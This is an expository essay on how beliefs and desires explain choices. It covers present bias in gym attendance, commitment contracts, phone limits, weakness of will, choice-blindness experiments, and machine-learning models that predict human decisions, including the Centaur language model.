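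Members who paid more per visit also tended to take longer to cancel, as one would expect if overconfidence caused both, although the correlation was only about 0.19. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that members might be overconfident about their efficiency instead of their self-control. A member who wrongly expects to finish work by six every evening will also go to the gym less often than she planned. The data therefore show that people mispredict their own behaviour more clearly than they show why.

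The belief-desire account easily explains why the member bought a gym membership. She wanted to exercise cheaply and falsely believed that she would go often, so her choice made sense given what she believed. It's harder to say what she wants on the evening she stays at home.

### Present bias

Economists usually model the problem by giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Let $u_0$ be the utility someone gets today and $u_1, u_2, \dots$ the utilities of later days. She values a plan at

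$$V = u_0 + \beta\,(u_1 + u_2 + \dots)$$

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1, today counts the same as any other day. If it is less than 1, she has present bias. (The full model also discounts later days steadily, but over a few weeks this makes little difference.)

Suppose β is 0.7, and that going to the gym on Monday takes effort worth 6 on the day and brings health benefits worth 8 later on. Staying at home is worth 0. On Sunday, the effort and the benefits both lie in the future, so a visit is worth

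$$0.7 \times (8 - 6) = 1.4$$

and she plans to go. On Monday the effort is no longer in the future, so the visit is worth

$$0.7 \times 8 - 6 = -0.4$$

and she stays at home. Her beliefs haven't changed, and neither have the figures of 6 and 8.

Ordinary impatience doesn't have this effect. If she instead counted each day as worth 0.7 of the day before, and the benefits arrived on Tuesday, the visit would be worth 0.7 × (−6) + 0.49 × 8, or about −0.3, on Sunday and −0.4 on Monday. Because both values are negative, she would never plan to go, and she wouldn't go.

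Each of her choices still follows from what she wants and believes when she makes it. But no single ranking of "go on Monday" and "stay at home on Monday" predicts both what she plans and what she does. A researcher who measured her utilities on Sunday, even by Ramsey's method, would wrongly predict her choice on Monday unless he also knew β and the date.

Even with β added, the model rules out many patterns of behaviour. It implies that people will do less than they planned of things that are unpleasant now and useful later, and more than they planned of things that are pleasant now and harmful later. If people changed their minds at random, they would go to the gym unexpectedly about as often as they unexpectedly stayed away.

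In the model, what a person wants her future self to do can also differ from what she expects to do. Suppose the effort of a visit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Looking ahead, she wants to go whenever the effort is below 8, which is 80% of days. On the day, she goes only when it is below 5.6, which is 56% of days. If she thinks her β will be 0.9, she expects to go whenever it is below 7.2, which is 72% of days. She then expects to fall short of her plan but underestimates by how much.

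The same overconfidence can explain why members take months to cancel. Suppose that cancelling takes effort worth $10, each day's delay wastes $2.33 in fees, and a member gives future costs only 0.7 of the weight she gives immediate ones (β = 0.7). Cancelling today costs her $10, while cancelling tomorrow feels like 0.7 × $12.33, or about $8.60. She therefore plans to cancel tomorrow, but the next day she faces the same choice and puts it off again. If she foresaw a delay of two days, the cost would feel like 0.7 × $14.66, or about $10.30, and she would cancel now. DellaVigna and Malmendier's version of this calculation, with the same β and randomly varying effort, gives delays of about 60 days, close to those they observed.

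Carrera and colleagues estimate that the average β of their gym members was 0.55, and that members believed it was 0.84. Five other studies they list give averages between 0.31 and 0.85. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in method, but it suggests that a β measured in the gym may not predict how someone will behave with money or a phone.

### Paying for restrictions

Someone who expects to be tempted has a reason to remove one of her own options, or to fine herself for using it, while a person whose preferences stay the same does not. Researchers have therefore offered people commitment contracts, which restrict their later choices or penalise them for missing a goal, and have treated acceptance as a sign that people know about their own present bias.

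In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that restricted access to their money, and 202 (28%) opened one. According to Carrera and colleagues, women whose answers to questions about money showed present bias were more likely to accept. The same wasn't true of men, or of women whose present bias appeared in questions about rice or ice cream.

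In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010), smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the rest lost it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered this contract accepted it, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points. The difference between the groups remained in a surprise test at 12 months.

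Even so, J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* reports that 66% of the smokers who signed up failed to quit, and that some of the effect may have come from frequent visits by deposit collectors. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

People who underestimate their present bias can easily choose a penalty that is too small. Suppose the gym member faces an effort of 7.5. She thinks her β will be 0.9, so she expects a later fine of 0.5 to be enough, because 0.9 × 8.5 is 7.65. But her β is really 0.7, and 0.7 × 8.5 is only 5.95, so she stays at home and pays the fine as well. She would have needed a fine of more than 2.7. Contracts of this kind can still work. *When Commitment Fails* reports a trial of another Philippine savings account,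 in which clients chose their own penalty for missing an instalment. On average, the offer greatly increased their savings at the bank.

### People who signed up for opposite contracts

Carrera and colleagues doubted that accepting a contract shows self-knowledge. They asked gym members to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in four weeks. The second option can never pay more, so the only obvious reason to take it is to make oneself go. It was chosen by 49% of members, and by 64% when the target was eight visits.

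They then offered members a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym 11 times or *fewer*. About 30% chose the conditional payment, including nearly half of those who had committed to going more. Members who took both contracts cannot have been using both for self-control.

These people probably had not misread the question. Those who expected to make frequent visits thought they were likely to succeed with the "more" contract and unlikely to succeed with the "fewer" one, even if they had accepted both. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudge what an unfamiliar contract is worth to them, while others tend to say yes to whatever a researcher offers. When few people want something, mistakes make it look more popular than it is. If 5% want a contract and everyone picks the wrong option 10% of the time, 14% will choose it.

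Another result seems to show the same thing, but it has another possible explanation. The researchers gave a random half of the members information about their past visits and, in later rounds, also told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. Members given both pieces of information made more realistic forecasts and were *less* likely to accept the "more" contracts. If people accept such contracts because they know their weaknesses, one might expect the opposite. But someone who learns how often she stays at home also learns that she may lose the $80, so declining can be the wiser choice.

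A contract for 12 visits added about 3.5 visits among members who had wanted it and 4.0 among those who hadn't. So the fact that a contract works, as the one for smokers did, isn't evidence that the people who chose it understood themselves.

Carrera and colleagues prefer to ask people to put a price on a reward. A member with stable preferences who expects to go 13 times should value a reward of $1 a visit at about $13. On average, members expected to go 12.9 times with that reward but valued it at $18.30, as if they were willing to pay for an incentive to exercise. Some of the difference may again reflect eagerness to say yes. When the researchers used only increases from one positive reward to another, they still found that members would pay about $1.78 for each extra future visit. Mistakes are less likely to distort this figure, because prices that are too high tend to cancel out prices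 that are too low. It suggests that members know about their present bias, though the estimates of β imply that they recognise only about a third of it.

### Limits on telephone use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, studied a commitment that people could revise every day. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. A random group could also use it to set daily limits on other apps, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% still had limits tight enough to matter in the last weeks of the study. The group's use of social media, web browsers and YouTube fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they wanted $4.20 to give up the limits for three weeks.

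Allcott and colleagues argue that Carrera's criticism applies less to their study. Their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks instead of accepting a strange contract once, and those who set tighter limits also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. This is a good answer, but the surveys led people step by step through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers think merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. People also moved about 12 of the 22 minutes to other apps.

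These participants predicted their own behaviour much more accurately than the gym members did. They underestimated their future use by only about 4%, perhaps because the surveys first reminded them of their recent use. In the first round of the gym study, however, showing members a graph of their past visits did not change their forecasts.

Using a model of present bias and habit, Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of the time people spent on these apps to self-control problems. This estimate depends on several assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The effect also varied widely between people. In a policy brief in *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The data are from 2020, before short videos became so common.

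### Davidson and Holton on weakness of will

Suppose that on Monday evening the gym member thinks, "It would be better to go", and deliberately stays on the sofa. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and in "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1969) Davidson argued that it conflicts with two very plausible principles. He set out three claims:

1. If someone wants to do x more than y, and believes she is free to do either, she will intentionally do x if she intentionally does either.
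2. If someone judges that x would be better than y, she wants to do x more than y.
3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that another available act would be better.

If the member judges that going to the gym is better than staying at home, then by the second principle she wants to go more. By the first principle, she will therefore go if she intentionally does either. But the third claim implies that she may stay at home anyway. The first principle is close to the idea that people's choices show what they want most, and the second is close to the idea that their sincere judgements show it.

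Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing judgements made relative to given reasons from outright judgements. Someone can accept that "given that the barometer is falling, it will probably rain" without concluding outright that it will rain. Similarly, the member may judge that, given all her reasons, going is better, yet conclude outright that staying home is better. Davidson's first two principles concern only outright judgements, so they don't rule out her case. She is irrational because she doesn't draw the conclusion that her reasons as a whole support, but she doesn't contradict herself. In Davidson's causal terms, the reason that most strongly moves her to act need not be the one she thinks best justifies acting.

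Donald Davidson gives the example of a man who has just got comfortable in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed. Then he gets up and brushes them. Present bias can't explain this, because he accepts discomfort now for a benefit later. Weakness of will therefore covers more than giving in to immediate pleasure.

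Davidson's solution is consistent but difficult to test. We can ask the member what her reasons support on the whole, but it is much less clear how we could discover her outright judgement except by seeing what she intends or does. If staying at home is the only evidence that she judged it better outright, we are inferring the judgement from the action it is supposed to explain, as we do when we say that Jones can't really have wanted the money.

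Richard Holton proposed a different account in "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999). He argues that a weak-willed person too readily gives up resolutions, which are intentions formed to resist inclinations the person expects to have later. If the member resolves on Sunday to go even if she is tired, and then decides on Monday, because she is tired, that a rest would be better, she is weak-willed, although she isn't acting against her judgement at the time. It would be sensible, though, to give up the resolution because of a sprained ankle.

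Researchers could look for both kinds of case by asking gym members on Sunday whether they have resolved to go, then messaging them at the planned hour to ask whether they think going or staying at home is better. The table classifies the members who then stay at home.

| At the planned hour | Had resolved to go | Had made no resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Still thinks going is better | Weak on both accounts | Weak only on Davidson's |
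| Now thinks staying is better, only because she is tired | Weak only on Holton's | A change of preference |

Finding many people in the top row would support Davidson's description, and finding many in the bottom left would support Holton's. The timing of the question matters because by Tuesday a member may have returned to her Sunday opinion and forgotten that she ever changed her mind. A second experiment could ask a random half of the people who think exercise is better to make a resolution to exercise. If that half goes to the gym more often than the other half but makes the same judgements, resolutions affect behaviour independently of judgement, as Holton's account requires.

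Some evidence from the study of phone use resembles Holton's cases. More than a third of participants said they often or always used their phones longer than they intended, and nearly as many said they told themselves "just a few more minutes". The limits they set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but use fell by only 22, mainly because they kept postponing the limits when they reached them. This looks like people revising a resolution a few minutes at a time, though nobody asked them when they postponed a limit whether they still thought it would be better to stop.

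### Whether to believe the plan or the act

When people say one thing and do another, an observer can trust what they said or treat what they did as showing what they really want. The advice to trust the act is ambiguous, because buying a gym membership is also an act. DellaVigna and Malmendier warn that someone who saw only the contracts would conclude that monthly members go to the gym at least twice a week. A person's attendance on past Mondays is a better basis for predicting whether she will go next Monday than her contract or her hopes.

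Carrera and colleagues judge whether their contracts benefit people by what those people want for themselves in advance. By that standard, those who accepted the "more" contracts lost between $8 and $19 on average. They acknowledge that the standard is controversial. One reason to accept it is that a member planning on Sunday gives every later day the same weight, whereas on each day she favours that day over the others. But planning is easy when she isn't tired yet, and she may have forgotten how unpleasant the gym is. Stated ideals can also express what people think they ought to want.

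In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues argue that policy should help people act on their long-run preferences while leaving them as much freedom as possible, for example by requiring apps to include time limits. About 42% of their participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, so a compulsory limit would override the preferences of many people who already use their phones as much as they want to.

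Researchers can judge between the plan and the act by asking people again once both the temptation and the effort are over. In the phone study, people with limits became more likely to say that their phones made their lives better. Those paid to cut down scored slightly higher on an overall measure of well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Neither group became detectably happier or less anxious. These results modestly support the plan, at least for phones. For the gym, researchers could ask members on Tuesday whether they are glad they went on Monday or glad they stayed at home.

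## Whether people know their own reasons: choice blindness experiments

A gym member who stayed at home on Monday might tell a researcher that she was tired, or that she didn't think one visit would matter. Outside the laboratory, the usual way to find out what someone wanted and believed is to ask. *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), from a group at Lund University, calls people's reports about their choices an "indispensable foundation" for research in the humanities and social sciences. But Davidson's poisoner could be wrong about his own motive. If ordinary people often are too, their answers are poor evidence about which beliefs and desires moved them.

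### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered.

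Many of those denials may have been true. Suppose 40 out of 100 shoppers take the right-hand pair. If position made no difference, about 25 would take it, so position may have changed the choice of only 15 of the 40. Those 15 also denied it, and we can't tell from the experiment which shoppers they were. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some people may also have denied it to avoid looking silly.

People also make the opposite mistake of crediting things that had no effect. In another of the experiments, 75 male students predicted how strong an electric shock they would accept in a study. Some read that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". This assurance had no effect on their predictions, but most of those who read it said that it did. Some of Milgram's obedient subjects, who had heard a similar assurance, may also have thought of it as a reason only when an interviewer asked. However,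 the students were imagining shocks to themselves, not to someone else.

### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, by judging what would plausibly cause it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may just have asked himself why anyone enjoys parties. He might have used private information only to check quickly that his worst enemies weren't there.

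If so, people who weren't involved should give the same explanations and be right equally often. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, so that they could calculate how much each fact affected the ratings. The readers then said how much they thought each fact had affected their ratings, and outsiders who had seen no file guessed how much each fact would affect such ratings. The table shows the correlations.

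| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what influenced their judgements of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. It is common knowledge that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

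That is a sensible standard, but the researchers applied it to very little data. Each correlation is based on only five facts, so chance could have changed it a good deal. They also averaged over all the readers, so the results don't show whether a woman who reacted unusually to the spilled coffee knew that she had.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

The stockings experiment shows that some shoppers were wrong about their reasons, but not which shoppers. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to identify individual cases. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly switched the photographs and handed over the one the participant had rejected. The participant then explained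 why they had chosen it.

Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even people who had unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. After the experiment, the researchers revealed the trick and let anyone who then thought they had noticed something pick out the suspicious photographs. Including these, and allowing for some wrong guesses, participants noticed at most 26% of all the swaps. Before revealing the trick, the researchers had described such an experiment as hypothetical, and 84% of the participants who noticed no swaps had said they would notice them.

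Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped compared the explanations for swapped photographs with those for real choices. They found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the explanations were. Participants were no more likely to laugh or to be lost for an answer after a swap. They questioned their own motives slightly more often, but in only 5% of the explanations they gave after a swap.

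Some participants praised a feature that only the face they were holding had, which can't have been why they chose the other face. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as its smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. So at least some participants still retained some information about their original choice.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also make up their explanations of real choices. The similarity between explanations of real and switched choices is weak evidence for this. In both cases, a participant could answer by describing what she finds attractive in the photograph in front of her. After a real choice, this would often give the right answer, because she probably likes the same things about the face as she did a few seconds earlier.

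In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call the effect choice blindness and present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Members of the group later extended the research from faces to opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people for their views on political issues and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When asked again a week later, their views had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was larger among participants who had been asked to argue for those answers.

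A person's explanation of an answer can therefore be false and still help to predict what they say a week later. A researcher who asks for reasons may also change the attitude she is trying to measure, much as repeated choices changed the preferences of Davidson and Carlsmith's subjects.

### Noticing without saying so

A participant might notice the wrong photograph and be too polite to mention it. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said interviews after the experiment ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that it does happen. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture in eight of 30 trials. The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

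Participants pointed out 56% of the wrong pictures during the task. When the researchers later revealed the trick and gave them a sheet of all the pairs, they identified 84%, with few false alarms. Learning of the trick can't fully explain this, because 30 of the 41 participants had already mentioned the wrong pictures when asked whether they had noticed anything special. Ten participants had said nothing during the task, and nine of them had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for choices they knew they hadn't made. Participants' pupils widened at wrong pictures even when they didn't mention them.

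This shows that silence is a poor measure of whether someone has noticed a swap, but it doesn't show that Johansson's participants noticed most of them. Grassi's participants looked at each picture for five seconds before explaining it, without any sleight of hand to distract them. They also saw eight wrong pictures, compared with three in Johansson's experiment, and became more likely to speak up as the experiment went on. Even during the experiment, they reported wrong pictures about four times as often as Johansson's participants did.

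Another objection is that the choices were trivial or nearly equal. Someone who barely prefers one face loses little by accepting the other, and may change her mind when she sees it again. Johansson and colleagues found that people were no better at noticing swaps between dissimilar faces, but this doesn't rule out the objection, because two women can look very different and be equally attractive. In Grassi's experiment, people who were more confident in a choice were more likely to speak up when they saw the wrong picture. But offering some of them a better chance of a prize made no clear difference, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that making choices more personally relevant didn't help younger participants notice swaps.

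Timing may also matter, because Johansson's participants gave their reasons only after they had the wrong photograph in front of them. They could have known why they were pointing at a face and forgotten the reason seconds later. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that poor memory alone doesn't produce the effect. But Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people might report their reasons more accurately if an experimenter told them to watch their own thinking and interrupted them while they were choosing.

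### A wrong cause or no reason

The shopper who denies that position mattered may still be right about her reason. Asked to find the best stockings, she wants to pick the best pair and believes that the right-hand pair is the best. In Davidson's terms, this desire and belief are her primary reason for pointing to it. If position caused the belief, she is wrong about where the belief came from, but right about the belief and desire that caused her choice.

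*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A less flattering possibility is that the shopper thought the pairs equally good, pointed to one because the interviewer wanted an answer, and thought of its fine weave only when asked why. In that case, she had a reason to point to one of the pairs but no reason to point to that one in particular.

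An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking shoppers to rate the quality of each pair before telling them they will have to choose one. If they rate the right-hand pair higher, its position affected what they believed. If they rate all four pairs the same, then choose the right-hand one and praise its weave, they probably invented the reason afterwards.

### When people report their reasons accurately

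People do much better when researchers ask about features they were deliberately comparing. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, recruited 300 Americans for each of three experiments and had them make 100 choices. In two of the experiments they chose between homes to rent, and in the third between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. A simple model gives each home a value of

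$$V = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_9a_9$$

where $a_1$ is how well the home does on the first attribute and $w_1$ is how much the person cares about it. If someone nearly always takes the larger home, whatever its kitchen is like, size must have a much larger weight than the kitchen. Morris and colleagues estimated each person's weights from their choices, allowing for people who used shortcuts such as looking at only one attribute. They then asked people what they thought their weights had been.

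The researchers correlated each person's reported weights with the estimated weights. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People were less accurate in reporting which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% got this completely right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

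The researchers then applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed each new participant all of one earlier participant's choices, and paid them for estimating that person's weights accurately. These observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the people who had made the choices. So people knew something about their own reasons that others couldn't work out from general theories or from seeing their choices. This surprised experts, as only three of the 147 decision scientists who forecast the average correlation for homes predicted a figure as high as 0.80.

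The experiment made self-knowledge easier, since participants had a list of the attributes and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. Nobody asked them whether a home's position on the screen had influenced them. Their accuracy is compatible with the shoppers' mistakes, because people can know which feature mattered most to them, among those they considered, without knowing what else affected the choice.

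A student thesis by Farber (2026) is much less favourable, reporting that only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named the attribute that most influenced their food choices. Guessing among the nine attributes would have been right about 11% of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, which is very few for estimating how much each of nine attributes mattered, so some people may have been right about themselves when the estimate was wrong.

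### How much a stated reason is worth

These mistakes make it harder to check which beliefs and desires caused an action, but they don't rule out that beliefs and desires cause actions. Johansson's participants pointed to a face before the swap, so a false explanation afterwards doesn't change what made them point.

Suppose that Jones stays in his chair and later says he thought he could claim on Monday. Before hearing this, an observer thinks it equally likely that he had the deadline wrong and that he couldn't tear himself away from the television. If he had the deadline wrong, there is a 90% chance that he would say so. If it was the television, and he knows himself and is honest, there might be a 10% chance that he would blame the deadline. His answer then raises the probability of a mistaken deadline from 50% to 90%. But a television addict might sincerely blame the deadline 60% of the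 time, because it is the more sensible explanation. The answer then raises the probability only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6$$

If addicts would blame the deadline just as often as people who really had it wrong, his answer would tell the observer nothing.

Asking Jones for the deadline before the draw would avoid part of this problem, because he would have nothing to explain yet. After the draw, his friend can still read him the small print and see whether he gets up.

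## Comparing the account with machine-learned predictors of choice

The theory of planned behaviour explains about 27% of the variance in what people do, and critics object that most of the variance is left unexplained. But some of it may be impossible for any theory to explain. If two people give identical answers to a questionnaire and only one of them cycles to work, a theory that relies only on those answers can't predict both correctly. To judge whether 27% is poor, we need to know the highest percentage that any theory could have explained.

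Machine learning can help test the belief-desire account because, with enough data, it can search for any pattern in people's choices, whether or not the pattern involves beliefs and desires. If it predicts choices only slightly better than the account does, the account was already close to the limit of how well they can be predicted. If it predicts them much better, we have to decide what that means for the account.

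### How much of behaviour is predictable

Being right 55% of the time about whether a share price will rise would be a great success, but the same score would be terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this comparison to argue that accuracy means little by itself. They propose a measure called completeness, which is a theory's improvement over a naive guess divided by the best improvement anyone could achieve:

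$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose the naive guess has an average error of 0.25, the theory 0.17 and the best possible rule 0.15. The theory removes about a third of the naive error, but it is 80% complete because it achieves 0.08 of the 0.10 reduction that is possible.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error with a lookup table. When many people have answered the same question, the table lists their average answer in nine tenths of the data, which the researchers use to predict the answers in the other tenth. With enough answers, no rule based only on the question can predict noticeably better.

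They applied this to 179 students in Zurich, who had said what guaranteed sum they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The naive guess for each sum was the lottery's average payout.

| Rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory's error is still large because students put different prices on the same lottery, and all of these rules treat every student alike. A rule that also used a student's earlier prices could do better. So the 95% means that a better formula for prizes and odds would improve predictions only a little, but learning more about the individual students may still improve them a lot. Every lottery had only two possible outcomes, and Fudenberg and colleagues warn that the figure may not hold for more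 complicated lotteries.

Expected utility theory's 11% is measured against a demanding baseline, the naive guess that people price every lottery at its average payout. That guess is already a simple version of the theory, in which utility is proportional to money, so the 11% measures only how much a curved utility scale adds.

Another test used games in which two players each choose one of three actions without knowing what the other will do. In one game, the first action pays 40, 10 or 70, depending on the opponent's choice, the second pays 20, 80 or 0, and the third pays 30, 100 or 60. Someone who expects the opponent to choose at random should take the third, which pays about 63 on average. The model that Fudenberg and colleagues tested also allows for more sophisticated players, but in these games it always predicted the action with the highest average payoff against a random opponent.

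In 359 games where no action was always worse than another, the forecast was wrong 49% of the time, compared with two thirds for guessing and 41% for the lookup table. The model was therefore 68% complete, meaning that it achieved 68% of the table's improvement over guessing. It was 97% complete in games where one action was much better than the others against a random opponent. A belief-desire forecast thus did almost as well as the lookup table when the difference in payoffs was large, even though it assumed that everyone held the same naive belief.

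### Theories that could fit anything

A theory can also be complete because it is flexible, as when an observer chooses Jones's beliefs and desires after watching him.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this flexibility by fitting a theory to imaginary data. They generate random sets of answers that obey only a few weak conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and find the closest the theory can come to each set. Restrictiveness is the average of the remaining error as a share of the naive rule's error:

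$$r = \text{average of } \frac{\text{error of the theory's best fit}}{\text{error of the naive rule}}$$

Suppose the naive rule has an error of 10 on each of three imaginary data sets. A flexible theory has errors of 1, 2 and 3, so its restrictiveness is 0.2. A stricter theory has errors of 7, 8 and 9, so its restrictiveness is 0.8. If both theories are 90% complete on real data, the stricter one's fit is more impressive, because it would have fit most other data poorly. The comparison of real shoppers with random ones rests on the same reasoning.

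A version of prospect theory with three adjustable numbers was not very restrictive. It also fitted the imaginary lottery prices quite well, so some of its success with the Zurich students comes from flexibility. A version with only the two numbers for how people weight probabilities was much more restrictive and fitted the real prices nearly as well. In the games, one model assumed that players expect their opponent to choose at random, and that they usually but not always pick the better-paying action. This model predicted well while ruling out most imaginary patterns. It was more restrictive than the theory with several levels of sophistication and fitted the real choices better.

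*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) suggests another way to deal with flexibility. The usual measure of completeness scores a theory at its best-fitting settings. The newer measure averages over the predictions the theory makes across its possible settings, so a theory scores lower if many of those predictions fit badly. An observer who had to forecast what Jones would do before learning anything about his tastes would score lower in the same way.

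### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

The lookup table needs many people to answer the same question, so it can't be used to test how well a theory predicts choices between gambles nobody has seen before. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems. The largest earlier data set had fewer than 300. The researchers trained neural networks, programs that learn a formula from examples, on about 9,000 of their problems and tested them on the rest.

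They built a series of networks with fewer and fewer restrictions. The first had to follow the expected utility formula, but it could learn any utility curve. The second could also learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory. The third could value each gamble in any way that ignored the other gamble. The last could also take the other gamble into account.

| Model | How often it predicted the majority's choice |
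|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.81% |

Expected utility achieves 90% of the possible improvement over a naive guess, and prospect theory 93%, if the naive guess is a coin toss and the unrestricted network is the best possible predictor. Expected utility scored only 11% with the Zurich students, but they were setting prices instead of choosing, and the naive guess was much better. A completeness score therefore means little unless we know what the naive guess was. The network may also have missed some patterns, in which case the true percentages for choices are lower.

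The largest improvement came from letting the network process both gambles together. How people valued a prize depended on the prizes in the other gamble, so no fixed scale of utilities could fully describe their choices. This pattern could appear in group data even if each person had a fixed scale, but Peterson and colleagues report similar results when they tested the models on individual participants.

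The network lets utility depend on the rejected option. It has to learn a rule for how the alternative changes the value of a prize, and that rule has to work for gambles it wasn't trained on. Expected utility theory can be defended in a similar way, by counting a million as a different outcome whenever the alternative is different, but this defence is empty because it includes no such rule.

Peterson and colleagues then tried to recover the network's accuracy with a model that people could understand. It has two utility curves, one of which gives extra weight to losses, and two ways of treating probabilities, one that uses them as stated and one that exaggerates small ones. A neural network takes both gambles as input and sets the mix of curves and the mix of probability treatments. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead gives a fixed probability that people will choose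 it. This model predicted the majority's choice 84.15% of the time, which recovers about three quarters of the unrestricted network's lead over prospect theory.

When Peterson and colleagues used only as much data as earlier experiments had, theories devised by people predicted choices better than neural networks did. The networks overtook the theories as the data grew. A forecaster who assumes that people weigh how much they want each prize by how likely it is therefore doesn't have to learn this from thousands of examples. It would be surprising if the assumption helped in this way but were badly wrong.

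### Centaur

All these models predict one kind of choice. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model intended to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. The researchers started with Llama, a language model from Meta trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They then trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices. The tasks include gambling, memory and learning, and each transcript contains the instructions, then everything one participant saw and did.

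The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, including a version of prospect theory. Centaur predicted these participants' choices better in all but one of the experiments that had a specialised model. Each score in the table below is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better.

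| Test | Centaur | Llama without further training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%, so the improvement is clear but not enormous. The margin is much larger in the task with a third option, mostly because the specialised model, which Binz and colleagues had fitted to a task with only two options, did badly there. It scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from choosing among three options at random.

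The comparison with new participants also gives Centaur an advantage. Each specialised model used the same settings for everyone, whereas Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to predict later ones. If her first 20 choices showed that she liked to try unfamiliar options, Centaur could adjust its forecasts for the rest. Some of its margin may come from adjusting to individuals in this way.

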